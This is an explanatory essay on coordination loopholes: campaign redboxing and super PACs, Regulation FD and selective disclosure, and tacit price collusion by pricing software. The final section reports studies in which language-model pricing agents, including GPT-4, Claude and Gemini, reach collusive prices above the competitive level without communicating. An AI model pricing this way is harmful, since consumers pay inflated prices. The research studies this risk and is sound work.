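In 2022 the FEC's commissioners voted 4–2 to find no reason to believe that anyone had broken the law (FEC, *MUR #7700*). The four in the majority, including the Democrat Ellen Weintraub, issued a joint statement that relied on the 2003 guidance and two earlier cases about campaign websites (Dickerson, Cooksey and colleagues, *Statement of Reasons*, 2022). In one of those cases, the FEC had dismissed a complaint about Katie McGinty's Senate campaign, which had posted a list of messages, named the voters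 who needed to hear them and hinted at the timing.

Dickerson and colleagues also doubted that VoteVets had needed the tweet. The group had already reported about $610,000 of spending in support of Buttigieg, its earlier ads had similar themes, and Nevada was the next state to vote after New Hampshire. These facts make a fairly convincing defence of VoteVets. The argument from the 2003 guidance is much broader, because it protects any instruction a campaign posts publicly, even if a super PAC follows it exactly.

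Two months earlier, the commissioners had split evenly over a complaint against a related group, VoteVets.org Action Fund, and the FEC closed that case without a decision. The FEC needs four votes to penalise anyone, and neither party can hold more than three of its six seats. In 2019 the FEC acknowledged that it had not penalised anyone for illegal coordination since *Citizens United*.

### The parts of a redbox

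Redboxing took a few elections to develop. Sharma reconstructed its history partly from interviews with a political consultant and a former party lawyer, both anonymous. Soon after *Citizens United*, party committees advised candidates to post their best attacks on their opponents, in the hope that super PACs would use them. This led to little spending, because super PACs couldn't tell which passages were meant for them. After the election, staff from campaigns, parties and super PACs met to discuss improvements and agreed to mark those passages with a red box. Super PACs later complained that checking so many websites every day took too long, so campaigns began to date their updates and the parties collected redboxes on special websites.

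So these political professionals worked out their code in private and then used it in public, much like firms that talk privately only to set up a cartel. Banning private talk during a campaign does little to prevent this, because staff can meet after the election and many of them move between campaigns, parties and super PACs.

A redbox has at least a message and a signal that sets it apart from the rest of the page, and most contain more. In 2020 the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), the party's organisation for House elections, posted one for Christy Smith, who was running against Mike Garcia in California. Nearly all the information super PACs needed was in a single sentence of it.

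| Part | What the DCCC wrote | What a super PAC could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Marker phrase | Certain voters "need to" see or read something | The text is an instruction |
| Audience | Men, especially Democrats, independents under 50 and Latinos | Whom to target |
| Medium | "read and see on the go" | Use direct mail and digital ads |
| Message | Garcia is already breaking his promise to be a moderate | What the ads should say |

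Elsewhere in the same redbox, the DCCC used "see" on its own, which suggests it wanted television ads. A campaign can leave out the red border, or the whole box, as long as super PACs recognise the other signals.

Many campaigns and parties also supply documents and footage. In September 2020 the National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), the DCCC's counterpart, posted an attack on Debbie Mucarsel-Powell, a Democratic congresswoman from Florida. The post included news stories, video clips and timestamps for the useful shots. Within days the Congressional Leadership Fund, a super PAC close to the party, was running an ad that used the stories and some of the footage. The footage saves a super PAC the cost of filming, and the documents help protect it, since an opponent can sue over a fabricated claim.

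### Do super PACs follow the instructions?

Sharma's main example comes from Montana. On October 11, 2018, Senator Jon Tester's campaign changed 56 words on its website. In a box headed "What Montanans need to know", it now called his opponent, Matt Rosendale, "no friend of veterans", listed four votes Rosendale had cast in the state legislature, and linked to a seven-page file of news clips and voting records. Five days later VoteVets and another outside group, Majority Forward, bought $850,000 of airtime. In their ad, a Vietnam veteran criticised Rosendale for each of the votes on Tester's page.

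VoteVets campaigns on veterans' issues, and legislative votes are public, so it might well have attacked Rosendale's record anyway. The choice of the same votes within five days is harder to explain as a coincidence, although the groups could have found those votes themselves.

For *Coordination in Plain Sight* (2024), the political scientist Gabriel Foy-Sutherland and Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center searched the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, for redboxes from the 2022 midterms. They found 429 instances from 240 candidates in 130 House and Senate races, according to *Check the (Red) Box*, a 2026 newsletter article. Super PACs frequently spent hundreds of times more to help these candidates than to help candidates without redboxes. In the Campaign Legal Center's *Voters Need to Know that “Redboxing” Remains a Widespread Problem*, Ghosh, whose employer campaigns against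 redboxing, describes the link as a correlation.

This correlation, though large, doesn't show that redboxing caused the spending. Super PACs concentrate on close races, and candidates in close races have the most reason to post a redbox. Suppose a super PAC spends $5 million on a candidate in a toss-up district and another spends $10,000 on one in a safe seat. The spending differs by a factor of 500 whether or not either candidate has a redbox. Campaigns may also post instructions because they already expect a super PAC to help. *Check the (Red) Box* adds that outside groups may have already planned to run many attacks in a race, in which case a redbox only helps them choose which attacks to prioritize.

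Comparing similar close races with and without redboxes would be more informative, as would checking whether spending rises just after a campaign updates its page. The evidence that redboxes influence what the ads contain is stronger. A University of Chicago dissertation, *Three Essays on Electoral Dynamics and Campaign Strategy* (2025), found redboxing and related tactics in hundreds of congressional races between 2012 and 2022, and super PAC ads that closely followed the specific instructions. This matters even if redboxing doesn't increase spending, because a campaign that chooses an ad's message, audience and medium gets much of the value of an ad it paid for itself. That is why the law treats coordinated spending as a contribution.

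### The 2026 midterms

Redboxes became more detailed in the 2026 elections. Colorado Newsline's *How mysterious super PACs and ‘redboxing’ are influencing Colorado’s Democratic primaries* reports that some campaigns updated their instructions every week or two. Manny Rutinel's campaign added text messages to its list of media on June 4. Four days later, Latino Victory, which supported him, announced another $1 million for television, digital and text-message advertising. The campaign of his opponent, Shannon Bird, specified which ads voters should see over the last three weeks and what to add "if budget allows".

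The website of Diana DeGette, a Colorado congresswoman, carried instructions for "Pro-choice and Project allied groups" to continue advertising on television and online. Pro-Choice Majority Action and Project 218 were spending money to support her. The instructions seem to have been meant for these groups rather than the general public, though anyone could read them.

NOTUS's *Democrats Embrace ‘Redboxing’ Loophole in Hot Congressional Races*, published late in the summer, examined candidates' websites in the closest House and Senate contests. More than a dozen Democrats and at least one Republican had redboxes, as did committees of both parties. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, wanted voters to hear about capping insulin costs, buying cheaper drugs from Canada and opposing "puppet politicians". The super PAC Lone Star Rising ran an ad with all three messages in the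 three media markets that Talarico's page had listed as most important, and in several others.

Super PACs didn't follow every instruction. Maura Sullivan, a House candidate in New Hampshire, asked for any ad to mention her name within the first five seconds. VoteVets took 11 seconds to mention it, though its ad borrowed several themes and the phrase "new generation of leadership" from her page.

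Five Democrats took down their pages after NOTUS asked about them. One of them, Randy Villegas in California, replaced his with a link to the DCCC's redbox for the same race, which listed the ZIP codes to target with digital ads. Campaigns had little to fear from the FEC, which had too few commissioners to make binding decisions. Sean Cooksey, one of the commissioners who had voted to clear VoteVets, told NOTUS that redboxing is legal and no threat to democracy.

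### Three ways to count a public request

Some local governments have written the identifying features of a redbox into their rules. Bailey quotes the rule in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which is nearly identical to Philadelphia's. Under this rule, an ad becomes a contribution if the group that paid for it acted on a candidate's instructions. A public message counts as an instruction only if it suggests both that voters should learn something and how to present it to them, for example with the phrase "voters need to see". The ad doesn't count as a contribution if the group shows that it had an independent reason to run it.

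Under a rule like this, VoteVets would probably have won the Buttigieg case by pointing to its earlier ads. In Montana, it would have had to show that it chose the four Rosendale votes without relying on Tester's page. The rule shifts the burden of proof to the people who know why they ran the ad. Foy-Sutherland and Ghosh consider this sensible because outsiders can almost never prove coordination.

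The defence could also excuse much redboxing. In 2022 Jessica Cisneros, a House candidate in Texas, used a redbox to ask for mail and digital advertising aimed at liberals, women and voters under fifty. Within a month, abortion-rights groups responded with a digital ad about reproductive freedom that used language close to hers. But one of the groups, NARAL, had endorsed Cisneros the year before and didn't need her redbox to choose abortion as a topic. It could probably have shown an independent reason for the topic, though perhaps not for the wording.

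Campaigns can also change the signals. Sharma, who favours federal guidance on these features, expects it to disrupt communication mainly in the short term, until campaigns and super PACs settle on new signals. Bailey adds that a list can catch innocent remarks. For example, a reporter might ask a candidate about state parks, and the candidate might reply that Mississippians "need to know" how an opponent voted on park funding. A group that then ran an ad about the vote could be in trouble because of the candidate's phrasing. Bailey considers this a minor First Amendment problem that might not make such a rule unconstitutional. The danger also seems limited, since the rule depends on whether the group acted on the remark, and the group may show that it had other reasons.

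In Congress, the Stop Illegal Campaign Coordination Act (H.R. 2476) would take a similar approach to federal elections. Colorado Newsline reported that by June 2026 the bill had the support of a handful of Democrats and no Republicans.

New York City's rule depends on whether the outside group used material that the candidate had posted. It is a receiver rule, which limits what a party may do with information however the party obtained it. A campaign therefore can't get around it by changing the colour of the box or the marker phrase. The difficulty is proving use, because although copied footage and odd phrases like "puppet politicians" are easy to recognise, two organisations can easily arrive at the same theme separately.

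Maine has taken a simpler approach by reading "request or suggestion" to include public requests. On May 27, 2026, the state's Ethics Commission discussed complaints about redboxes posted by three Democrats running for governor. According to *Maine Ethics suggests going further than federal rules in policing candidate communications* (McCauley, 2026), the five commissioners unanimously agreed to circulate a warning. It says that if a group runs the ads a candidate requests in a redbox, the candidate has probably received a contribution, which may be over the legal limit, even if the two never spoke in private. The commission will investigate if a complaint gives it sufficient grounds.

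The rule treats a request on a website the same as one made in a phone call. It also puts pressure on candidates, who can most easily avoid the problem because they run no risk if they post no redbox. But the warning does not ban redboxing. A lawyer for one of the three campaigns called it a ban in all but name and asked why the commission wouldn't just say that redboxing was illegal. Jonathan Bolton, the assistant attorney general who drafted the guidance, acknowledged that it was open to interpretation and could lead to a lawsuit over free speech. The commission agreed to look into asking the legislature for a clearer law.

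### When the super PAC gives the advice

All of these repairs assume that the candidate posts the instructions and the super PAC follows them. In what Bailey calls reverse redboxing, the super PAC instead publishes research or advice for the candidate, and often takes over work that a campaign would normally do itself.

J.D. Vance's 2022 campaign for the Senate in Ohio is one of Bailey's main examples. Before Vance became a candidate, the billionaire Peter Thiel gave $10 million to a super PAC called Protect Ohio Values. The super PAC recruited staff who later joined the campaign, filmed Vance's launch and built a list of small donors. From July 2021 it also posted polling results and advice on a public blog. Almost nobody outside Vance's circle knew the blog existed, and a rival candidate's staff found it only a few months before the May 2022 primary.

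In February 2022 the super PAC posted a script for an ad in which Vance would speak to the camera about his mother's addiction and drugs coming over the border. The group added, "But we're the Super PAC, so we can't do that," and offered to spend $80,000 a week to broadcast such an ad. In April the Vance campaign released an ad on the same themes, with a similar closing line about children losing their parents. Vance had already written a bestselling memoir about his family, so the campaign may not have needed the suggestion.

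Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign used a similar arrangement on a larger scale. The super PAC Never Back Down started with $82.5 million that DeSantis had raised as governor of Florida. It organised canvassing and paid for some of his flights, and its consultants posted debate advice on their website. It reported $89 million in operating costs and only $38 million in independent spending on ads and other messages for or against candidates.

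A super PAC and a politician can plan much of this in private before the politician legally becomes a candidate. The coordination rules apply to candidates, and federal law doesn't consider someone a candidate until they have raised or spent at least $5,000. Before then, the two sides can discuss who will do what and how they will communicate later. They can then carry out the plan through public posts.

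Reversing the Allegheny rule would not solve the problem. Suppose a super PAC writes on its blog that a candidate should run an ad about small businesses. If the candidate later ran one, it would count as coordination unless she could prove she had planned it before the post appeared. Any interest group could keep a candidate from discussing a subject by publicly suggesting that she discuss it. As Bailey points out, the Supreme Court has been particularly protective of candidates' speech since *Buckley*, and it would be very unlikely to accept such a rule.

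That objection is strong when a super PAC supplies an idea, but weaker when it supplies something expensive. A regulator could count a poll or a recruited workforce as a contribution if the campaign used it, without restricting what the candidate says. As Bailey notes, the FEC's rule on coordinated communications is too narrow for this, because the statute covers all coordinated spending.

Bailey thinks it may be impossible to ban either form of redboxing effectively without violating the First Amendment. He would rather make super PACs less attractive. One way is to let donors give candidates unlimited amounts, as eleven states do in their own elections. Another is to let parties coordinate freely with their candidates, which the Supreme Court was considering whether to allow when Bailey wrote.

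### What changed for parties in June 2026

Federal law had long limited how much parties could spend in coordination with their candidates. The 2026 limit for most House races was $65,300. Republican Party committees sued over the limits in 2022, together with Vance and another candidate. The Supreme Court struck the limits down in *NRSC v. FEC* on June 30, 2026, overruling a 2001 decision that had upheld them.

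The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the Court accepts restrictions on campaign money only to prevent the exchange of contributions for official favours, or the appearance of it. Donors might try to get around the limits on gifts to candidates by giving to the party instead, but the Court thought other rules already dealt with that. A gift that a donor directs through the party to a particular candidate counts towards the donor's limit for that candidate, and parties have to disclose their donors.

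A party and its candidate can now plan any amount of advertising over the telephone. Super PACs must still follow the coordination rules, as Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues explain in *NRSC v. FEC* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden. Hong and colleagues expect donors to find parties more appealing than before, but not to abandon super PACs. A person can give a national party committee's general account only $44,300 a year, so Thiel would have needed about 226 years to give $10 million. Corporations cannot give to that account at all.

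States that want to restrict redboxing will have to show that they are preventing corruption in the narrow sense the Court accepts. The safeguards the Court relied on in the party case are weaker for super PACs, because donors can give them unlimited amounts and disclosure can come too late to inform voters. One super PAC, which had reported only $7,000 in donations up to April, spent $300,000 in support of Senator John Hickenlooper less than two weeks before Colorado's June 30 primary. It did not have to name its more recent donors until July 15.

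The ruling does not seem to have made redboxes obsolete. When NOTUS checked later that summer, the DCCC and the NRCC both still had pages of instructions online. Each committee can now spend any amount on an ad it has discussed privately with its own candidates, but it still can't discuss an ad privately with a super PAC.

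## Why does a ban on selective disclosure fit securities law better?

A campaign can exploit a gap in the coordination rules by posting instructions for a super PAC on its website, because making the instructions public doesn't remove the harm those rules are meant to prevent. Publication does remove the harm that Regulation FD is meant to prevent, so a company complies when it publishes its profit forecast instead of giving it privately to a fund manager.

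Regulation FD applies to most publicly traded American companies. According to the SEC, it covers disclosures by senior officials, and by employees who regularly deal with investors, to brokers, analysts, fund managers and shareholders likely to trade on the news. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, or to customers and suppliers in the ordinary course of business. A company can also share information with its lawyers and bankers, and with anyone who expressly agrees to keep it confidential.

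The rule applies only to information that is both non-public and material. Information is non-public if it isn't yet available to investors generally, and material if reasonable shareholders would be likely to care about it when deciding whether to invest. The SEC refused to make a fixed list of material information, but it told companies to be careful with earnings, mergers, and the gain or loss of a contract, among other things. A company official who privately tells an analyst that earnings will match analysts' expectations has probably broken the rule, because the analyst learns that no surprise is coming. A hint is treated the same way as a direct statement if its meaning is apparent.

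If the official knew that the information was material and non-public, or was reckless about it, the company must publish it at the same time as the private disclosure. If the disclosure was an honest mistake, the company must publish within 24 hours of a senior official recognising the mistake, or by the time the New York Stock Exchange next opens, whichever is later. A press release followed by a conference call that anyone can join is enough. A company can therefore correct an honest mistake by publishing the information afterwards, but it cannot correct a deliberate tip to a fund that way.

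### Would the harm remain if everyone heard?

Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and its finance chief learns of losses that make them worth only $45. If the finance chief warns one fund, which sells 100,000 shares at $50 before the news comes out, the fund avoids a $500,000 loss and the buyers bear it. If the company tells everyone at once, the price drops before the fund can sell at $50. Shareholders still lose money, but none of them can pass the loss to a buyer who hasn't heard the news. The company also can't reward a friendly analyst with the news, because the analyst's competitors have it too.

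In antitrust and campaign finance, making a message public does not remove the harm. Any passenger could have listened to the earnings call where AirTran answered a question about baggage fees, but passengers in Atlanta still paid $15 a bag. The harm came from two airlines raising a price together, and it would have been the same however many people heard the answer. Voters can likewise read a redbox, but the candidate still gets the advertisement they asked for, paid for by donors who could not legally have given the campaign that much.

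A ban on private messages can work when the harm would go away if everyone heard them, as it mostly would in securities law. Price fixing and campaign coordination would still be harmful in the open, so pushing those messages into public channels does not solve the problem.

The contrast between coordination and selective disclosure is not perfect. Publicity removes some of the harm of coordination, since an opponent can reply to a redbox and a customer who hears about a price rise early may have time to switch. And investors who hear the same news at the same time are still not equal. A hedge fund with a model of the company ready will trade on an earnings call long before most small shareholders have read the press release. The SEC accepts this. It objected to advantages that come from access to insiders, not to those that come from "skill, acumen, or diligence".

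### Did analysts lose their advantage?

Researchers can't watch most private leaks, so they look for traces in share prices. If managers have been tipping off an analyst, the analyst's next forecast should contain real news, and the price should move more around the time it comes out. Gintschel and Markov (2004) measured these movements, up or down, over two years around the start of Regulation FD in October 2000. They counted from five days before each forecast or recommendation, because prices had already begun to move by then. After the rule took effect, the impact of analysts' reports on share prices fell by 28%, as Soltes (2018) notes in *What Can Managers Privately Disclose to Investors?*

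That doesn't mean leaks fell by 28%. They could have fallen by much more, because analysts' own research also moves prices, whether or not managers help them. But the rule arrived as the dot-com bubble was deflating, and investors may have been paying less attention to analysts anyway. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the market. A later court case provides a better test because it weakened the rule without changing its text.

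### Siebel Systems and the meaning of body language

*Managers' Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) describes an SEC lawsuit against the software company Siebel Systems over a private meeting with an investment firm and an invitation-only dinner. Siebel had been gloomy about its business in public, but its chief financial officer sounded more cheerful in private. A salesman at Morgan Stanley, the bank that hosted the dinner, told a client that "the body language was positive". People who had been in the room bought shares, and the price rose by 8%. The investment firm, which had held no Siebel shares in the relevant funds for about a year, bought 222,400 within a day.

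In September 2005 a federal judge dismissed the case. The judge compared the private remarks with Siebel's public statements, found them equivalent in substance, and held that an official may describe public information in positive or negative terms. The judge considered the jump in the share price relevant, but not enough by itself to prove that the remarks were material. The SEC then brought no cases under Regulation FD for four years.

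Ali and colleagues examined 3,065 companies' shares on every trading day from a year before the ruling to a year after it. Their basic model is

|r| = α + β₁P + β₂A + β₃S + β₄(A × S) + ε.

Here |r| is the size of the day's price movement, up or down. P is 1 around a company's own announcements, A is 1 within a day of an analyst's forecast or recommendation that did not closely follow such an announcement, and S is 1 after the ruling. ε is the movement the model doesn't explain. β₂ is the extra movement around analysts' reports before the ruling, and β₄ is the change in that extra movement after it.

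Ali and colleagues estimated that the extra movement roughly tripled after the ruling, from 0.04 percentage points (β₂) to 0.13 (β₂ + β₄). For comparison, a company's own announcements added 0.76 points. But when they compared each company only with itself, the extra movement rose by just a quarter, from 0.24 points to 0.30. The increase appears under every method they tried, but its proportional size depends a good deal on which method is right.

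Several checks suggest that leaks were the cause. Foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States through depositary receipts are exempt from Regulation FD, and reports about them did not become significantly more informative. Ali and colleagues also found no change when they repeated the test with false dates for the ruling, eight months earlier or eight months later. The increase was larger for reports in which the analyst mentioned a recent meeting with management, although these made up only about 2% of the observations with analyst reports. When they extended the data back to 1999, they found that the ruling had returned the price impact of analysts' reports to roughly its level before Regulation FD.

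The effect disappeared after the SEC resumed enforcement in September 2009, but the evidence that enforcement caused this is weaker. Over the four years without enforcement, analysts' reports moved prices by an extra 0.19 points, about twice the increase in the first year alone. Those years included the financial crisis, when fear may have made investors react more strongly to analysts. Ali and colleagues call renewed enforcement a likely explanation but want a more thorough study. The rise in the first year is better evidence because it came well before the crisis.

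One lost case could plausibly matter so much because shareholders cannot sue a company merely for breaking Regulation FD, whereas customers can sue companies that fix prices. When the SEC stopped enforcing the rule, companies had nobody else to fear. Ali and colleagues also surveyed 76 partners at law firms and interviewed three. The interviewees thought that managers had relaxed about tone, and one said that managers were "not going to get hung by the body language". But they thought managers were still careful to give the same numbers in public and in private.

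### What investors learn in private meetings

Regulation FD restricts what managers say in private meetings but allows the meetings themselves. Solomon and Soltes (2015, *What Are We Meeting For?*) obtained one company's records of 935 one-on-one meetings with 340 institutional investors between November 2004 and March 2010. They compared the records with the investors' quarterly shareholdings. After quarters in which the investors who had met management bought more than usual, the company's shares beat similar companies' shares by 3.1% a month on average. After the other quarters, the company's shares lagged by 3.5%.

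The same investors' trades did not predict the share price in quarters when they had no meeting. This suggests that the pattern isn't just better investors getting more meetings, though the difference between quarters with and without a meeting just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Investors might also ask for a meeting when they already know something, so Solomon and Soltes looked separately at meetings held at conferences, whose dates neither side chooses. They found much the same pattern, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an investor can still decide whether to attend.

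Only hedge funds traded better after meeting company managers, with no detectable improvement among pension funds, banks and investment advisers. If the managers had been revealing next quarter's earnings, almost all the investors they met should have profited, so the hedge funds were probably asking better questions or making better use of the answers. The managers said that they were cautious and had the company's top lawyer present.

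The evidence comes from one company that volunteered its records, which a company with something to hide would be unlikely to do. Most of the meetings also took place in the four years when the SEC brought no cases, so the results may reflect how Regulation FD works without enforcement more than how it works at its strongest.

The SEC deliberately left room for this kind of advantage. A company cannot privately disclose important news by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. But it may give an analyst an unimportant fact that, unknown to the company, completes the analyst's picture. For example, an investor who already suspects that a new factory is behind schedule may need only a passing remark about overtime at the old one to confirm it. Lawyers call this the mosaic theory. The SEC wanted to protect this kind of research, but only people who can get a meeting with the company can learn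 the final fact.

Even the people who apply the rule disagree about what it prohibits. Soltes showed 30 managers and 70 regulators seven invented conversations, based on questions investors had asked in private. On average, 65% of the managers and 62% of the regulators thought a conversation probably or certainly broke the rule, and neither group was unanimous about any of the conversations. In one, a chief executive reveals informal talks about selling the company, and 24% of the regulators thought this was probably fine. The samples are small, but if regulators cannot agree on a case like that, a manager has plenty of room to interpret the rule generously.

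Managers seem to use that room to favor investors they like. *Reg FD's Dilemma*, a post by Asay, Clor-Proell and Durney on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes two experiments with 273 investor relations officers, who handle companies' dealings with shareholders. The officers told preferred investors more than other investors, even though both asked identical questions and the officers considered them equally knowledgeable. Asking the officers to think beforehand about what was material didn't narrow the gap and may have widened it.

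### Closing the remaining private channel

Cartels that are afraid to talk by telephone can communicate through public earnings calls instead. Under Regulation FD, by contrast, information leaks through the private conversations that the rule still permits. Asay and colleagues therefore suggest requiring companies to webcast every meeting with investors, as some already do voluntarily. That would be a much stricter channel-based ban, and it should work here because a manager's cheerful tone gives no investor an edge if everyone can hear it. However, managers might say less. Ali and colleagues note that managers have a reason to keep good news private, since investors can sue over a public statement that turns out to be too optimistic.

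In *Private Investor Meetings in Public Firms*, Bengtzen traces much of the trouble to the rule's design. The rule restricts companies but not the investors they talk to, so an investor who receives important news by mistake can trade on it in the hours before the company publishes it. The company must release the information but doesn't have to say that it made a mistake. Investors therefore have good reason to pay for meetings, and brokers have built a billion-dollar business, known as corporate access, on arranging them.

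Insider trading law doesn't reliably catch the listeners either. In one case, a manager at the computer maker Dell passed on news of upcoming results, and two investors made $62 million from it. An appeals court held in 2014 that this was not illegal insider trading, and the SEC did not allege a breach of Regulation FD. By 2017 the SEC had brought only 13 actions under the rule. It settled 12 of them, for small penalties that the companies usually paid, and lost the other, against Siebel.

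Bengtzen would first require companies to announce that a selective disclosure has occurred, so that shareholders could see how often it happens. This is cheaper than webcasting every meeting, but it relies on managers to admit that what they said was material. Bengtzen recognizes this weakness and would go further by treating the disclosure of valuable information as a transaction in company property that managers must report.

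The SEC has not taken up either idea. As of July 2026, the eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, the US government's online text of the rule, shows no amendment after 2011, and the SEC does not appear to have proposed one in 2025 or 2026. Other reforms could still affect how the rule works. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones. According to Covington's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026), Regulation FD would still apply and companies could keep holding quarterly earnings calls.

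The law firm SRFC warns that longer gaps between reports may leave companies with more unpublished information to leak. Confirming an old forecast could also become riskier. SEC staff advise that a company may privately confirm a published forecast, but that the confirmation can itself be material, depending partly on how much time has passed. An analyst learns more from hearing that a five-month-old forecast still stands than from hearing the same about last week's.

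### When competitors are listening too

Publishing information to protect investors also gives it to competitors. Suppose an airline plans to cut its flights next spring, and an analyst asks an executive about it over lunch. The plan is probably material, so under Regulation FD the executive must either decline to answer or disclose it publicly. The SEC's recommended format, a press release followed by an open call, would also inform every other airline. If the executive adds that the cuts will work only if other airlines make them too, the public statement could become evidence in an antitrust case even though it complies with securities law.

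The two laws don't strictly contradict each other. Regulation FD requires a company to publish its plans only if it shares them with favoured investors. A company can obey both laws by saying nothing, or by discussing its own results without mentioning its rivals. Saying nothing is hard in practice, though. When the SEC was drafting the rule, some commenters told it that market pressure would keep companies talking to analysts and shareholders. A confidentiality agreement doesn't help much either, because an analyst who signs one cannot publish the information and a fund manager who signs cannot trade on it.

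The airline study can't show whether Regulation FD has led companies to signal to their competitors more often, because its transcripts begin two years after the rule took effect. The rule does give companies an innocent explanation for speaking in public. It explains why a Delta executive would discuss capacity on an open call rather than over lunch with one analyst, but not why the executive had to say how much the whole industry should cut.

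## Can pricing software coordinate without exchanging messages?

A regulator can tell airline executives to stop discussing what the industry should do, but it can hardly tell airlines to hide their fares, because customers need to see them. Competitors see the fares too. Firms may be able to keep prices high without talking to each other if each can see and respond to what the others charge.

Suppose n identical firms sell the same product and every customer buys from the cheapest. At the monopoly price the firms together earn M per period, so each gets M/n if they share the market equally. A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes almost all of M, but only until they see its price. From the next period on, they all charge what the product costs to make and nobody earns anything. As before, δ is the value today of one unit of money due next period. Sharing the monopoly profit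 forever is worth (M/n) / (1 − δ) to each firm, and undercutting is worth M. A firm will therefore keep to the monopoly price as long as

(M/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms need a δ of at least 1/2, four need 3/4 and ten need 9/10. The two petrol stations in the earlier example needed 2/3 because they still made some profit after their collusion broke down, which made the punishment milder.

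The calculation involves no messages. Each firm only has to see its rivals' prices and expect those rivals to react, so a ban on talking doesn't affect this part of collusion.

The condition is also easy to meet. If firms can borrow at 10% a year and change their prices daily, δ is about 0.9997, and by the formula about 3,800 firms could sustain the monopoly price. Nothing like that happens in practice. One reason is that the calculation, like the folk theorems, doesn't explain how the firms settle on the monopoly price. The same δ would sustain any lower price above cost equally well.

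For firms to collude without talking, one has to raise its price first and lose customers until the others follow. Delta faced this risk with its baggage fee until AirTran spoke. Chassang and Ortner (2022) review the field in *Regulating Collusion* and call it "in a sense surprising" that firms don't manage to collude tacitly, which they attribute to the high cost of such failures to coordinate. They worry that pricing software could be better at tacit collusion than people are.

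### Learning by trial and error

The best-known evidence that software can find a collusive price by itself comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). The study used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimates of how profitable each price will be after each combination of recent prices. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates one table entry based on the resulting profit. In the basic version, two programs chose among 15 prices, so each had a table of 3,375 entries. The programs could not communicate, had no prior information about the market and were not instructed to collude.

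Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setup. The programs typically ended up charging somewhat less than the monopoly price but far more than the competitive price, which is what firms would charge if they ignored how rivals might react later. When one program cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Adding competitors weakened the collusion, but it was still substantial with three or four.

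The punishments matter because programs that have failed to learn how to compete can also charge high prices. Some critics think this explains many of the results. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a paper on Q-learning, notes that Abada and Lambin attribute the apparent collusion to imperfect experimentation. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports that other researchers found no collusion when Q-learning programs experimented enough, and that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) studies programs that cannot remember past prices and so cannot punish anyone. Those programs should eventually reach competitive prices, but this can take an extremely long time.

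Critics also doubted that any firm would wait for such programs to learn. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of repetitions to settle, although their prices began to rise much sooner. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) puts the figure at about a million, which would take more than a century at one price change an hour. Frick tested a newer algorithm that also uses each result to update its estimates for similar prices. It could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about six years at the same rate. In 36% of the tests, the rival's punishment made a one-off price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a firm could profit from cutting its price, but the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent.

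Six years is still slow, but evidence from real markets suggests that collusion can develop faster. Frick describes a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where nearby competitors had both adopted pricing software, average margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years. Margins did not change significantly where only one station had adopted it. If the software had only made stations better at judging demand, a lone adopter should have benefited too. But we can't tell from the margins exactly how the programs came to raise prices.

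### Sellers built on language models

A language model can start setting prices without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4 compete for 300 periods at a time. Each agent received both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for itself to read in the next period. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit but did not tell it that its competitor was a program.

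Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with instructions that repeated that profit was important, and 21 times with instructions that mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level in both cases, but the profit-focused instructions led to substantially higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The general result also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

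To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of these runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price was about 4 cents higher on average, for a product that cost a dollar to make. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount. Avoiding price wars therefore seems to be part of the explanation, although the agents mentioned price wars in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans.

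The agents' actual punishments look mild compared with the textbook threat to compete away all profit. With the profit-focused instructions, when a competitor's price was 10 cents lower, the agent's own next price was only about 1 cent lower.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) found that prices can stay high with very little punishment. Lee put four sellers in each market and gave them the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods. The table gives averages for the last 50 periods. Its last column shows profit, where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level.

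| Sellers | Price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0% |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 100% |

The GPT sellers mostly charged so much that they lost customers altogether, so their negative figure is not a sign of competition. In four runs the Gemini sellers also priced too high, staying at their opening price of 3.00, which earned each of them less than half the competitive profit.

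Every Gemini seller in the study opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50. Four copies of either model therefore started at the same price without exchanging anything, which made it much easier to settle on a common price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped moving. After that, Gemini sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18% of the time. A seller that dropped from the monopoly price to 1.50 while the others stayed put would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Prices seem to have stayed high mainly because the sellers rarely changed them, and much less because the threat of retaliation deterred undercutting.

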